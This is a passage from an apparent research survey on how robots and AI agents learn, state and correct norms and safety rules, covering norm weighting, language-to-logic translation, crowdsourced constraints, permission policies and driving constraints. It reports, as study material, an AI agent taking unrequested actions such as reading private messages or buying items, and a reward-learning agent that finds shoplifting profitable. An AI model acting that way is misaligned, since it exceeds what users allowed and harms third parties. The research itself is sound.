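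A robot could instead learn the rules' relative importance by watching someone follow them. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, start with a known set of norms and look for the weights that make the best norm-following policy most similar to the observed behaviour. They tested this on a nine-square grid where an agent's goal was to spend time in a good square and avoid a bad one on the way. The method needs examples in which the norms conflict, since it can't infer which norm matters more from behaviour that satisfies them all. Because the method produces weights, a large enough gain can again outweigh a serious breach.

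Removing a rule poses a different problem, because the owner has to name it exactly. Kasenberg and colleagues propose approximate matching, or a clarifying question when the robot is unsure which rule the owner means. A question is safer in the shop example, where the ban on theft begins "I must not leave the store" and loose matching could delete it when the owner says "You may leave the store".

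A stranger can also change the robot's rules. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest allowing only trusted users to remove norms, and perhaps making some moral norms impossible to remove. The second measure matters because norms often protect people who are not the robot's users. For example, the ban on theft protects the shopkeeper, who has no control over the orders the owner gives. But a permanent ban would not be enough as long as newer rules outrank older ones, because a thief could add a rule that overrides it. The system would also have to limit how high a new rule can rank and who can rank it that high.

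### From a sentence to a formula

The planner can handle a broad range of temporal logic, but the part of the system that interprets English accepts only one "always" or "eventually", applied to conditions joined by "and". Each condition may be negated and may mention at most one object. This covers "never leave while holding something you have not bought", but not "wait in the store until I call", which needs an "until", or "give the watch to Anna", which relates two things.

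Translating the robot's rules into English also loses information. To keep its sentences short, the robot describes the shopping rule as "I must leave the store while holding everything", which sounds all-or-nothing, although the planner counts each item separately. The published grammar for users' rules includes "every" and "some" but has no way to express a count. An owner who repeated the robot's sentence back to it as a rule might therefore give it a different rule.

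Other researchers have tried to cover more of the language by asking the speaker what she means. According to *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), most translators produce a single best formula and ignore other readings. Its method keeps those readings. *ReasonSTL* (2026) describes interactive tools in which users give feedback to refine the formula or settle its meaning. Much of this work uses signal temporal logic, which adds clock times and measured quantities to "always" and "eventually". For example, $\mathbf{F}_{[0,15]}\,p$ means that $p$ must be true at some point in the next 15 seconds.

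Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh (2022), in *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, combine questions with demonstrations. Given the command "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube", their system generates nine possible formulas. It asks whether the order matters and discards six of them when told that the lamp comes first. It then asks for any missing details, such as time limits, and tests the remaining formulas on a demonstration. The right formula must accept the complete demonstration but reject every shorter part of it, on the assumption that the person would have stopped earlier if that had been enough.

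The researchers tested the system on machine-written paraphrases of ten commands. It found the exact formula for 71 to 100 per cent of the paraphrases, depending on the command, after one or two demonstrations and one to three questions on average. For "Always don't hit into walls" the rate was 80 per cent, which is low for a safety rule. A program that knew the correct formula answered all the questions, so these figures probably overstate how well the method works. The questions can also change the meaning of a command. When the system asked how many seconds the rule about walls should last, the answer was 1,000, so "always" became a rule that expires in less than 17 minutes.

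*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) separates vague sentences, which leave out a necessary detail, from ambiguous ones, which have more than one reading. A trained detector looks for vagueness first, and the system asks questions until nothing is missing. It then checks for ambiguity. If it finds any, it writes several candidate formulas, translates them back into English, and asks a question based on their differences. On two collections of requirements, its formulas were 67 and 71 per cent accurate against reference formulas, compared with 53 and 57 per cent for the best earlier system.

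Ten graduate students and researchers, each with at least three years' experience of the logic, answered its questions. When two of them clarified the same requirement, the resulting formulas still differed about 13 per cent of the time. Three computer science students with basic training correctly judged whether a requirement was ambiguous in only 72 to 73 per cent of cases, compared with 91 to 93 per cent for the detector. People are unlikely to resolve an ambiguity they haven't noticed, so it helps if the machine points it out.

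A clear sentence can still become a wrong formula. Fang and colleagues' main example says that if signal $x_1$ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, signal $x_2$ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. After two questions, the sentence specifies a decrease of 0.5, with the 30 seconds starting when $x_1$ first exceeds 0.2. The system then produces

$$\mathbf{F}_{[10,150]}(x_1 > 0.2) \rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}(x_2 < 0.5).$$

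Under Fang and colleagues' definitions, the 30 seconds in this formula start at time zero, whatever $x_1$ does later. The translator also changed "decrease by 0.5" to "stay below 0.5". Both mistakes arose after the sentence was settled, so a question about behaviour could reveal them but further questions about the sentence could not. This is a good reason to pair any translator with something like "suppose".

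### Stated rules or inferred rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning might avoid the trouble of stating rules, because it observes what people do and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that this is not enough for ethical conduct, and introduce an early version of the shop to show why.

In that version, a trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent. If the shop catches the agent stealing it, the agent receives a penalty of 100. Ignoring a small penalty for time, buying is worth $60 - 30 = 30$ and stealing is worth $60 - 100p$, where $p$ is the probability of getting caught. Stealing is therefore worth more than buying whenever $p$ is below 0.3. A second agent that infers its reward from watching the first will learn to shoplift too. Arnold and colleagues concede that any method of learning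 morals by observation has this problem. They think it is worse with an inferred reward, because the reward has no separate item called "theft" that someone could find and correct in conversation.

They also argue that behaviour is a poor guide to the norm behind it. One person may respond to someone in pain by calling a nurse and another by holding the patient's hand, yet both may be following the same norm. A robot that only copied what it saw could reproduce either action without being able to explain its purpose or recognise a third action that would serve it as well.

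Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested a further objection, that ordinary reward functions have no memory. They simulated a robot that had to care for a sick person if the person's latest signal gave consent, and stop if it withdrew consent. At each step, each kind of signal had a probability of 0.1, and the robot's description of the situation did not record earlier signals. They trained a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on 30 correct runs of 30 steps each. In all 500 trials, the learned policy took the wrong action in 30 to 70 per cent of steps.

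An obvious objection is that the designer should add the person's current consent to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues answer that knowing what to add is almost the same as knowing the norm. Their answer is convincing for norms that nobody has foreseen, but less so for consent to care, which any competent designer would include. The comparison was also one-sided, because the experiment showed the rival method failing but didn't show their own succeeding. They expected that their method, which infers explicit norms from behaviour, could find the consent rule in principle, but said that the search would take a long time in practice.

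The strongest argument for explicit norms is that people can inspect and change them, as the shopping robot's owner does. Their weakness is that the wording may not capture the purpose. If the shopkeeper gave the robot the watch as a present, the rule would still forbid the robot to leave, because it had not bought the watch. Arnold and Scheutz, from the same laboratory, address this problem in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, observing that rigid interpretation often misses a norm's spirit.

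In 2025 the laboratory returned to the shopping task with Scheutz and Little's *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, which presents a method for learning simple, explicit "deontic" rules, meaning rules about what an agent must or may do, from demonstrations. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a given state, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats each one as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden unless instructions or evidence indicate otherwise. Ordinary reinforcement learning then only has to choose among the permitted actions.

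They tried this in a simulated supermarket with monitors for twelve norms, including bans on shoplifting, bumping into people and blocking the exit. For the task of fetching a basket, 1,000 demonstrations gave the learner an obligatory action in 278 of the 349 squares where it had to act. It completed the task nearly every time from the start of training, while an unrestricted learner needed about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. On the full shopping trip, an unrestricted learner could commit more than 50 violations in a single early attempt. The restricted learner committed none, as expected, because it repeats only actions from violation-free demonstrations and every action in the simulation succeeds.

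By comparing two complete trips, the method also found more general obligations: get a basket, pick up items, pay and leave. An agent that stores these can explain that it had to pay before leaving, much as the earlier robot did. But Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligation" may only be the best action in that state. A shopper who always turns left at the fish counter may be following a habit rather than a norm. The supermarket's real norms came from the programmers, who wrote the monitors and penalised the demonstrating agent for violations while it learned. Unpredictable surroundings cause more trouble, because a robot that someone jostles into an unfamiliar square has no permitted action there and no rule for getting out.

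## Lay people writing safety rules for a teaching game

Unlike the shopping-robot studies, *Let's Keep It Safe* (Mandel, Best and colleagues, 2019) had ordinary people write safety rules. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote them for a planned automatic tutor in Riddle Books, an online game that teaches children of about eight to eleven to draw diagrams of mathematical word problems.

A child who gets stuck in the game can press a button for a hint. The original hints did not seem to help much, so education experts looked at particular diagrams where children had got stuck and wrote a new hint for each. Showing each hint only with its own diagram also worked poorly, probably because this was too restrictive. The developers wanted a reinforcement learning system to try the hints more widely and learn which ones helped. But a hint written for one diagram can be bad advice for another. For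 example, a hint about drawing a block for six flying cats is wrong for a child who has already drawn it. With about 100 hints and 540 states, each a game level plus a diagram, there were about 54,000 combinations, and few experts knew the game well enough to judge them.

### Precision before coverage

Mandel and colleagues suppose that there is a function $C(s,a)$ that is true when action $a$, here a hint, is safe in state $s$. Nobody has this function written down. The workers' answers supply an approximation, $\hat{C}(s,a)$, and the tutor may show a hint only where $\hat{C}$ is true. The main measure of success is precision:

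$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{pairs where } \hat{C} \text{ and } C \text{ are both true}}{\text{pairs where } \hat{C} \text{ is true}}.$$

Coverage, usually called recall, is the share of all safe pairs that a worker allowed. Suppose a hint is safe in 50 states. A worker who allows it in only ten of them has a precision of 100 per cent and a coverage of 20 per cent. A worker who allows it in 100 states, including all 50 safe ones, has full coverage but a precision of 50 per cent. Mandel and colleagues put precision first because allowing a hint in an unsafe state misleads children, while forbidding it in a safe one deprives some of them of useful help. Since a worker could get perfect precision by allowing almost nothing, they also counted how many pairs the workers allowed.

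The definition doesn't specify how many moves ahead to consider when judging whether a move is safe. Mandel, Best and colleagues (2020), in *Using the Crowd to Prevent Harmful AI Behavior*, asked 299 workers whether moves in a simple driving game were safe. When a move led to a square where every exit ended in a crash, 3 to 6 per cent called it safe. When the trap was one forced choice further away, 40 to 51 per cent did. The answers changed little when mistakes cost the worker part of a bonus, or appeared to cost the next worker. People seem to mean long-term safety when they say "safe", but many lose track of the consequences after a couple of steps. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield computes such traps in advance.

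### Judging one hint at a time

In the simpler of the two interfaces, a worker saw a child's diagram and a hint and judged, yes or no, whether the hint was safe. Each hint was known to be safe for the diagram its author had in mind, so the researchers used those pairs as test questions. They discarded the work of anyone who answered no to one.

Only 27 per cent of the remaining "yes" answers were correct. Someone answering at random would be right as often as the hints were safe, so this may not have been much better than guessing. Extra training did not help, as only 25 per cent were then correct. The share rose to 61 per cent when the researchers added a trick question and discarded anyone who got it wrong. The question was a fake hint that no child should see, which congratulated the worker and said how many questions were left. But that figure came from only nine "yes" answers, and the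 same design scored 30 per cent in the next experiment and 24 per cent in a later one.

The largest improvement came from making it more work to approve a hint than to reject it. Workers who approved a hint had to explain why in at least eight words, while those who rejected it could move on. Precision was 87 per cent (about 13 correct answers out of 15), against 30 per cent (about 7 out of 23) for the trick question alone. If the 15 answers were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 96 per cent, but they came from only nine people.

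A repeat gave a precision of 73 per cent (8 out of 11), compared with 45 per cent when workers had to explain both kinds of answer, but this difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.12$). The drop in yes answers, from 32.5 to 10.3 per cent, was much clearer. The method probably works partly by making people think and partly by making lazy people say no, either of which is useful for this purpose.

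### Building a rule from menus

Judging 54,000 pairs separately would take a very long time. The other interface showed the worker one hint and asked for a rule about where it applied. The rule began "The action applies to", and the worker completed it from a menu offering "all states", "no states" or "a state if". The last option opened more menus for describing the child's diagram, such as "the larger value is a bracket". A button then showed one example state that the rule included and one that it excluded, and the worker could call up more examples and revise the rule.

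Rules that combine "and" with "or" need brackets, which are awkward for people who don't program. Mandel and colleagues illustrate this with a rule for driving: the road is wet and the tyres resist skidding, or the road is snowy and the tyres have studs. Read strictly from left to right, it would demand studded tyres on a wet road too. Their interface asks only whether the next "and" or "or" belongs inside or outside the nearest closing bracket. A worker can build the rule like this:

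1. $(\textit{wet} \wedge \textit{grip})$
2. $((\textit{wet} \wedge \textit{grip}) \vee \textit{snowy})$, choosing "outside"
3. $((\textit{wet} \wedge \textit{grip}) \vee (\textit{snowy} \wedge \textit{studs}))$, choosing "inside"

Apart from a limit on length, this is enough to express any Boolean rule, meaning one that depends only on which of the menu's conditions are true. Any such rule can be written in the same form as Hayes and Shah's formulas, with "and" combinations joined by "or". The worker starts each new combination outside the bracket, puts its second condition inside, and adds any others outside again. The menus also offer the negative of every condition.

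The proof covers only the conditions on the menu. Riddle Books had eight types of condition, and Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that many situations did not fit any rule exactly, such as when the precise position of a bar mattered. Hayes and Shah's robot had the same limitation when its vocabulary lacked a word for a shiny floor.

### More answers for the same money

For the comparison between the interfaces, Mandel and colleagues spent about $109 on each:

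| | Single cases | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Workers left after filtering | 26 | 7 |
| Pairs marked safe | 269 | 1,246 |
| Precision | 24% | 41% |

The difference in precision was statistically significant ($p = 0.02$), though the researchers had expected rules only to do about as well as single cases. If the percentages hold for all the answers, the rules produced about 510 correct permissions at 21 cents each, and the single cases produced about 65 at $1.67 each.

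But the rules would also have produced about 735 wrong permissions, compared with about 204 from single cases. A tutor that obeyed the rules directly would have many more chances to mislead a child, even though its precision was higher. The filter for rule writers may have contributed to the wrong permissions. It removed people whose rule excluded the state where the hint was known to be safe, but it would have passed a rule that allowed the hint everywhere.

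The comparison also favours rules in several ways. The single-case workers had the trick question but did not have to explain each "yes". The version that required explanations had reached 87 per cent, but nobody compared it directly with rules. Workers chose which job to take, and the rule jobs took about 22 hours to fill up and finish, compared with little more than an hour for the single cases, so the rule writers may have been more patient. The significance test treated 102 sampled rule answers as independent, but they came from seven people, and one bad rule would make many of the answers wrong.

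Mandel and colleagues suspected that bots had completed some of the tasks. They had tightened the entry requirements after a poor pilot, but the single-case result still fell to 24 per cent. The first author alone judged which answers were correct, without seeing which interface had produced them. Using one judge is reasonable for arithmetic hints, where most mistakes should be obvious, but a second judge would have shown how many cases were debatable. A single judge would work less well where people disagree about what is harmful, because workers whose values differed from the judge's would be marked wrong.

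Mandel and colleagues conclude that the constraints were "not quite ready for direct deployment". They suggest that experts could confirm the workers' answers instead of starting from scratch. At 41 per cent precision, an expert would reject more than half of those answers. Reading the rules would be quicker but may not be reliable. *STL* (2023) tested 62 people, including experts in formal logic, on whether sets of logical rules would keep an agent safe, and their average accuracy was 45 per cent. The experts were overconfident about how easy such rules are to interpret. An expert checking a hint rule would probably do better to look at the states it allows.

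Mandel and colleagues recommend using both interfaces. Single cases attract more workers and bring answers quickly, while rules cover far more cases for the same money. Answers about single cases could also be used to suggest improvements to a rule. In 2020 they added that people can judge single cases when the menus offer no suitable rule. Their example is an advertising system that showed baby products to a woman whose child had been stillborn. Staff could write a rule that withholds such adverts from users whose recent posts have drawn many sad reactions. If no rule fits an advert, they could choose "no users" and then approve individual cases. For an advert that is harmless to everyone, they need only choose "all users", which is much faster than approving one person at a time.

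### Have people become better at it?

Later studies use different tasks, so their error rates can't be compared directly with the 41 per cent figure. They suggest that software has become better at turning a person's words into a working rule, but not that people have become better at deciding what the rule should allow.

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 people without programming experience sort 100 YouTube comments into those they wanted to keep and those they wanted to remove. Each person then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, building a filter by labelling examples, by writing keyword rules or by describing unwanted comments to GPT-4. The researchers avoided the problem of an outside judge by scoring each person's filters against that person's own choices.

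Rules had precision 9.7 percentage points higher than labelled examples, which resembles the earlier result. However, these filters marked comments to remove rather than comments to allow, so missing an unwanted comment is the mistake that corresponds to showing a bad hint. Rules were no better than labels on recall, which measures those misses. Written descriptions, which had similar precision to rules and recall 23 points higher, are the clearest sign of progress, at least for preferences that people can describe.

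Precision hardly improved as people worked on their rules and descriptions. Narrowing the kinds of unwanted comment they had already described took more thought, and they tended to add new kinds instead. One participant pasted an unwanted comment into the instructions as an example, and the filter still let it through. Newer models may well follow such instructions better, but some participants could not put their preferences into words and found it easier to label examples.

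Language models can now also write the formal rule. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model drafted a rule from one sentence of policy in five runs. The final rule passed six hidden test cases in every run, though two runs needed a syntax correction first. This removes much of the need for menus and brackets, but someone still has to decide what the policy sentence should say.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest recent test of that decision, and its results are less encouraging. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an AI agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another group set rules beforehand for spending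 money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

People who wrote rules blocked 97 of 245 unrequested actions, or about 40 per cent, while those who judged every action blocked 59.6 per cent. This is the opposite of what Mandel and colleagues found, but few of the failures came from rules that were too permissive, since only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead did so automatically under an "allow" rule. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. For private data, "never" would have stopped every unrequested action without blocking anything the task needed, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

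Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. All 31 rule writers whom the agent asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight said yes, and many people would want that call made. The day was also scripted, with no real money or messages at risk, and the four categories were very broad. The rule writers felt no less in control than the others did, and the study cannot explain why they approved more actions.

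Another approach is to predict a person's decisions from earlier ones, so that nobody has to write a rule. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports 94.4 per cent accuracy for its model's high-confidence predictions. It also reports that people still grant more access than they should, so a model that predicted their choices perfectly would repeat that mistake.

Yan suggests showing people examples of the cases a rule would send back to them, much as the hint interface showed included and excluded states. A person's repeated answers could also become a narrower rule for them to confirm, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient. Single cases would then help to write the rules, as Mandel and colleagues proposed. People would also need to be able to withdraw a rule that turned out badly. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that most commercial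 agents allow this, but few of the research systems it surveyed do.

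## Driving rules learned from examples and corrected by a person

A program can also draft a rule from examples of good behaviour, so that a person only has to correct it. This suits rules that people find easier to follow than to state. *Do agents dream of abiding by the rules?* mentions the unclear boundary between tax planning and tax avoidance. Driving has such rules too. A driver who steers round a pothole with two wheels on the verge probably couldn't have said beforehand exactly when leaving the road is allowed.

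*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* defines its subject as inferring the implicit constraints that experts follow from records of their behavior. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers the whole reward, but here the designer can supply the reward for the task, such as reaching a destination quickly, and only the constraints have to be inferred. The results are often hard to check because they consist of many separate judgments about single situations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* instead extracted general rules from human trajectories. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) builds on that work with rules that later examples can override, and a person can intervene during learning.

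### From one bad move to a general rule

Symplex starts with trajectories from expert drivers and a simulated driving task that has no norms. It trains a policy by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. The car takes the action with the highest estimate. Without norms, it may cut across the grass at a bend because that is quickest.

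The program then looks for an action that the policy rates highest but that never appears in the experts' trajectories, and treats it as forbidden. Deane and Ray call this a seed constraint. Suppose the seed is "at square (3, 4), go east", which takes the car onto the grass. Banning only that move would achieve little, since the car could still cut the corner one square later.

Inductive logic programming turns the seed into a rule. Cropper and Dumančić (2022), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, describe it as machine learning whose goal is a set of logical rules that generalises the training examples. The program needs a rule that covers the seed and similar moves on any map, but none of the experts' moves. "Never move to a square that is off the road" does this. "Never go east" would also cover moves that experts make on every eastbound road, and "Never go east from (3, 4)" would cover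 only the seed.

Symplex then subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the car breaks a learned rule. After $n$ rules, the reward has the form

$$R_n(s,a) = R(s,a) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,\mathbf{1}[\text{rule } k \text{ forbids } a \text{ in } s], \qquad w_1 < w_2 < \dots < w_n,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Newer rules carry larger penalties. The program retrains the car on this reward and looks for the next seed. A car that has learned to keep off the grass might still run red lights, for example.

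The method can mistake an action that drivers had no reason to take for one that is forbidden. If none of the recorded drivers had a destination down a certain side street, turning into it looks just as suspicious as running a red light. The problem is worse in Scheutz and Little's supermarket learner, which forbids nearly everything that nobody demonstrated, whereas Symplex questions only the moves its policy favours. *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, by Baert, Leroux and Simoens, explains that such methods produce compliant policies when the experts keep to the constraints, but many real drivers speed.

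### Reading a clause aloud

With the variables renamed, the rule about staying on the road is

$$\textit{invalid}(a) \leftarrow \textit{at}(a,x,y) \wedge \textit{go}(a,d) \wedge \textit{move}(x,y,d,x',y') \wedge \neg\textit{onRoad}(x',y').$$

The arrow means "if", and $a$ stands for a situation together with the action taken in it. The clause forbids driving off the road. A move is invalid if the car is at $(x,y)$ and goes in direction $d$, that direction leads to $(x',y')$, and $(x',y')$ is not on the road. The letters can take any values, so the clause applies even on maps that are new to the program. Another learned clause forbids entering a junction when the light is red.

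A third clause, about a pothole, is shorter but easier to misread:

$$\textit{invalid}(a) \leftarrow \textit{at}(a,x,y) \wedge \textit{beforePothole}(x,y,d) \wedge \neg\textit{go}(a,d).$$

The pothole clause makes a move invalid if the car is in front of a pothole and does not go in direction $d$. In the junction clause, $d$ is the direction of the junction. If $d$ were likewise the direction of the pothole, the rule would require the car to drive into it. The clause makes sense only if $d$ is the direction that takes the car around the pothole, and a reader has to check the programmer's definition of *beforePothole* to confirm this.

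Deane and Ray tested the system in SUMO, a traffic simulator, with two norms: stay on the road, and enter a junction only on green. Symplex learned clauses for both, and the car reached its goals while keeping to them. *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Deane and Ray, 2025) gives a fuller account of the method, which learned hard constraints in simulated traffic more efficiently and accurately than existing methods. These results show that the program can combine predicates it already has into the right rule, but it could not have learned the junction rule without a predicate for traffic lights, just as Hayes and Shah's robot could not mention a shiny floor.

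Each clause also applies to only one move at a time, so it cannot express a rule about order, such as stopping at the line before pulling out. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns rules in temporal logic from demonstrations. It pits an algorithm that proposes formulas against a reinforcement learner that has to act within them.

### A pothole in the road

Deane and Ray then gave Symplex new expert trajectories on a ten-by-ten grid with a pothole in the road. The car could get past it only by driving on the verge, which the first rule penalises.

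Suppose that each off-road square costs 5 points, entering the hole costs 20 and reaching the destination earns 50. On a single-lane road, the detour takes three off-road squares: one beside the car, one beside the hole and one beyond it. If the cost of time is small enough to ignore, the totals are:

| Choice | Total |
|---|---|
| Stop in front of the hole | 0 |
| Drive through the hole | 50 − 20 = 30 |
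| Go round on the verge | 50 − 15 = 35 |

The car goes round the hole by driving onto the verge, as it did in Deane and Ray's demonstration. If both rules were hard, the car could enter neither the hole nor the verge, and it would never arrive because no other square leads onwards. Deane and Ray call their rules defeasible, meaning that another rule can override them.

However, the exception exists only in the penalties. The clauses contain an unconditional ban on leaving the road and a rule about potholes, but don't show which takes priority. A longer detour can also change what the car does, as with the delivery robot and the wet square. If a fence lengthened the detour to five off-road squares, the car would drive through the pothole.

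Setting the penalties by the order in which rules are learned makes sense for exceptions, which people usually discover after the rule they qualify, but less sense for unrelated rules. If the car learned about red lights before potholes, running a red light would carry a smaller penalty than hitting a pothole, and a car that had to do one or the other would run the light. The shopping robot had a similar problem with its newest rule.

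AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes another penalty-based framework that was hard to manage when norms conflicted. Its successor ranks the norms, much as the shopping robot's planner ranks its rules, and treats each as a separate objective.

Keeping the clause as well as the penalty helps when the car moves to a new town. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when constraints are built into a reward, the resulting policy may be unsafe in a new environment. Transferring the constraints themselves largely avoided this problem.

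### Rejecting a rule or supplying an example

Symplex can run on its own, but a person can intervene when it proposes a clause. Its rule learner, Acuity, comes from network security. Ray and Moyle designed it to help experts understand new phenomena when the evidence is scattered across large amounts of data, as they describe in *Towards expert-guided elucidation of cyber attacks through interactive inductive logic programming*. The experts can reject or alter the logic rules it learns, according to the University of Bristol's *BIAS 22*.

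In the pothole case, a person could rebut "never leave the road" as soon as the program proposed it and direct the search towards clauses that contain *beforePothole*. She would need to know that the predicate exists.

She could also supply an example. She or the program picks one move from a larger unlabelled collection, in this case a car leaving the road in front of a pothole, and she marks it as acceptable. The proposed rule forbids that move, so the program has to look for a narrower rule. Deane and Ray call this titrating an example. It requires less of her than a rebuttal, because she only has to recognise that one move is fine.

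The narrower rule might be "never leave the road unless a pothole is straight ahead", but this permits only the first of the three off-road moves. Once the car is on the verge, the pothole is beside its path, so the rule forbids the next move along the verge. As a hard rule, it would strand the car on the grass. The person could change the exception to "unless a pothole is nearby", but she would be more likely to notice the fault by watching the car than by reading the rule.

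*Symplex* illustrates these two interventions but doesn't measure their effect on driving. Deane's thesis, *Neurosymbolic learning of constrained behavioural policies through environmental exploration and expert interaction*, reports measurements from other tests. In the video game Pacman, Symplex followed its rules about as well as earlier systems whose rules people had written by hand, and the interactive features helped it reach more accurate and efficient rules sooner. A formal user study found that these gains extended to real users, and suggested that a visual interface made the system easier to use. These results are good evidence that people can help the program find a rule, but weaker evidence that they would notice a plausible driving rule that goes wrong at the second move.

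An earlier robot put the exceptions into the rules. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) taught a robot which objects it may handle or throw away. The robot accepts general rules as well as permissions and bans for particular objects. When someone states a rule, it looks for exceptions among the permissions it already has and narrows the rule to fit them. The researchers reason that "Don't touch my stuff!" often means "while I'm using it", because speakers leave out what the context makes obvious. They assume that speakers seldom mean something broader than they say, so the robot does not extend the rule to everyone's belongings.

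A single interruption can teach this robot several things. If someone stops it from picking up a mug and says "Don't, that's Casey's!", it learns who owns the mug, that it must leave the mug alone, and that ownership is the reason. If it already knows not to throw away owned objects and someone stops it from throwing something away, it can infer that the object probably has an owner. The robot is often unsure who owns an object. When it is 75 per cent sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, it leaves the wallet alone only if the user has set the threshold for certainty below 75 per cent, so robots with different thresholds can respond differently to the same sentence.

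### Rules that no demonstration contained

Good drivers rarely get into the situations where a rule matters most. For example, drivers who never stop on a pedestrian crossing can't show what a car stopped there should do next. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) combines demonstrations at a crossing with one rule written by an expert. The model distinguishes 384 situations, about 81 of which never occur in the demonstrations, and the rule lets it evaluate those too.

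In *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) add an operator's rules to a reward that a neural network has learned from demonstrations. The network gives high rewards to states that resemble the demonstrated ones. Retraining it for every new rule would be laborious, so they leave it unchanged and lower the reward for selected states.

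They compare two ways of doing this. To compile a rule, a program searches in advance for states that the network rewards but the rule forbids, and places a "patch" around each one. Leaving out a weighting between parts of the network, the patched reward is

$$r'(s) = \operatorname{clip}\big(r_0(s) - \lambda S(s)\big), \qquad S(s) = \min\Big(1,\ \sum_j \eta_j\, e^{-\|z(s)-c_j\|^2/2\sigma_j^2}\Big).$$

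Here $r_0$ is the original reward, $z(s)$ is the network's internal summary of the state, and $c_j$, $\sigma_j$ and $\eta_j$ are the centre, width and strength of patch $j$. The number $\lambda$ scales the whole reduction, and "clip" keeps the result between zero and a maximum. A patch with strength 0.8 contributes 0.8 to $S$ at its centre, about 0.49 at a distance of one width and 0.11 at two widths. Before adding a patch, the program normally checks that the patch would not reduce the reward for demonstrated behaviour that the operator wants to keep.

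The alternative is to check the rule at every training step and reduce the reward whenever the robot breaks it. Both versions are soft constraints. Malomgré and Simoens call the second one runtime enforcement, but unlike the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues built, it doesn't block actions.

The main test used eight simulated four-legged robots in corridors with two-way traffic. The operator gave them four rules, which were to keep clear of walls, stay near the demonstrated route, keep to the right and keep a distance from other robots. The demonstrations did not favour the right side, which accounted for 50.6 per cent of their corridor states. With the compiled rules, the robots spent 98 per cent of their time on the right, up from 50 per cent, and collisions fell from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot.

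Checking a strict version of the rule at every step led to about 23 per cent fewer collisions than the patches did, 0.209 per robot instead of 0.271. It also reduced throughput, the amount of work the robots got done, by about 18 per cent, from 2.27 to 1.87. When Malomgré and Simoens adjusted the methods so that each produced 0.90 collisions per robot, throughput was 3.83 with the patches and 3.03 with the strict check. A graded check, with penalties that depended on how badly the robot broke the rule, reached 3.63. Much of the difference between the patches and the strict check may therefore come from how harsh the penalties were.

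Compiling a rule can also leave gaps. After patching, 6.0 per cent of the states that the network rewarded were still too close to a wall, down from 18.9 per cent. A check at every step would catch those states. The compiled version is also much harder to inspect. An operator can read "keep to the right" in a second, but compiling turned the four rules into 972 patches in a space that only the network uses.

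The numbers in a rule also have to suit the machine. With four robots and a required separation of 0.35 of a corridor cell, the distance rule only reduced collisions from 0.72 to 0.71. A robot covered about that distance between decisions, so the penalty came too late for the robot to turn away. At 0.50, the same patches prevented two-thirds of the collisions. An operator who knew only that robots should keep their distance would have no reason to suspect that 0.35 was too small.

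Compilation seems most promising when checking takes a lot of time or effort, because a person could judge some states in advance but could not watch every step of training. Malomgré and Simoens suggest this use but did not test it, since simple programs made all the judgments in their experiments.

### When the rule conflicts with the task

In the corridors, the robots could follow the rules and still reach their goals. Malomgré and Simoens also tested rules that conflicted with the task, using a simulated four-legged robot called Ant that earns 10 points for each checkpoint it passes. The rules limited its speed, body tilt and hip speed. About 78 per cent of the states in the demonstrations broke at least one of these limits, so the network had learned to reward behaviour that the operator now wanted to forbid.

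| Method | Return | States breaking a limit |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 2.89 | 88.4% |
| Compiled patches | 5.22 | 80.2% |
| Strict check at every step | 0.20 | 1.9% |
| Graded check at every step | 1.72 | 1.6% |

The patched robot earned a higher return than the original but still broke the rules four-fifths of the time. The robot under the strict check obeyed them by barely moving, like the car stuck between the pothole and the verge. The graded check did better, with slightly fewer violations and more than eight times the return. Most of the runs stopped about halfway through the planned training, so the figures could change. The checks also withheld the learned reward whenever a reading fell outside the demonstrated range, which may explain some of the lost movement.

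A check is the better choice on violation rates, but the patches are better on returns. Someone has to decide how much slower the robot should walk to stay within its limits, because that can't be determined from either measure.

### Rules from a one-bit warning

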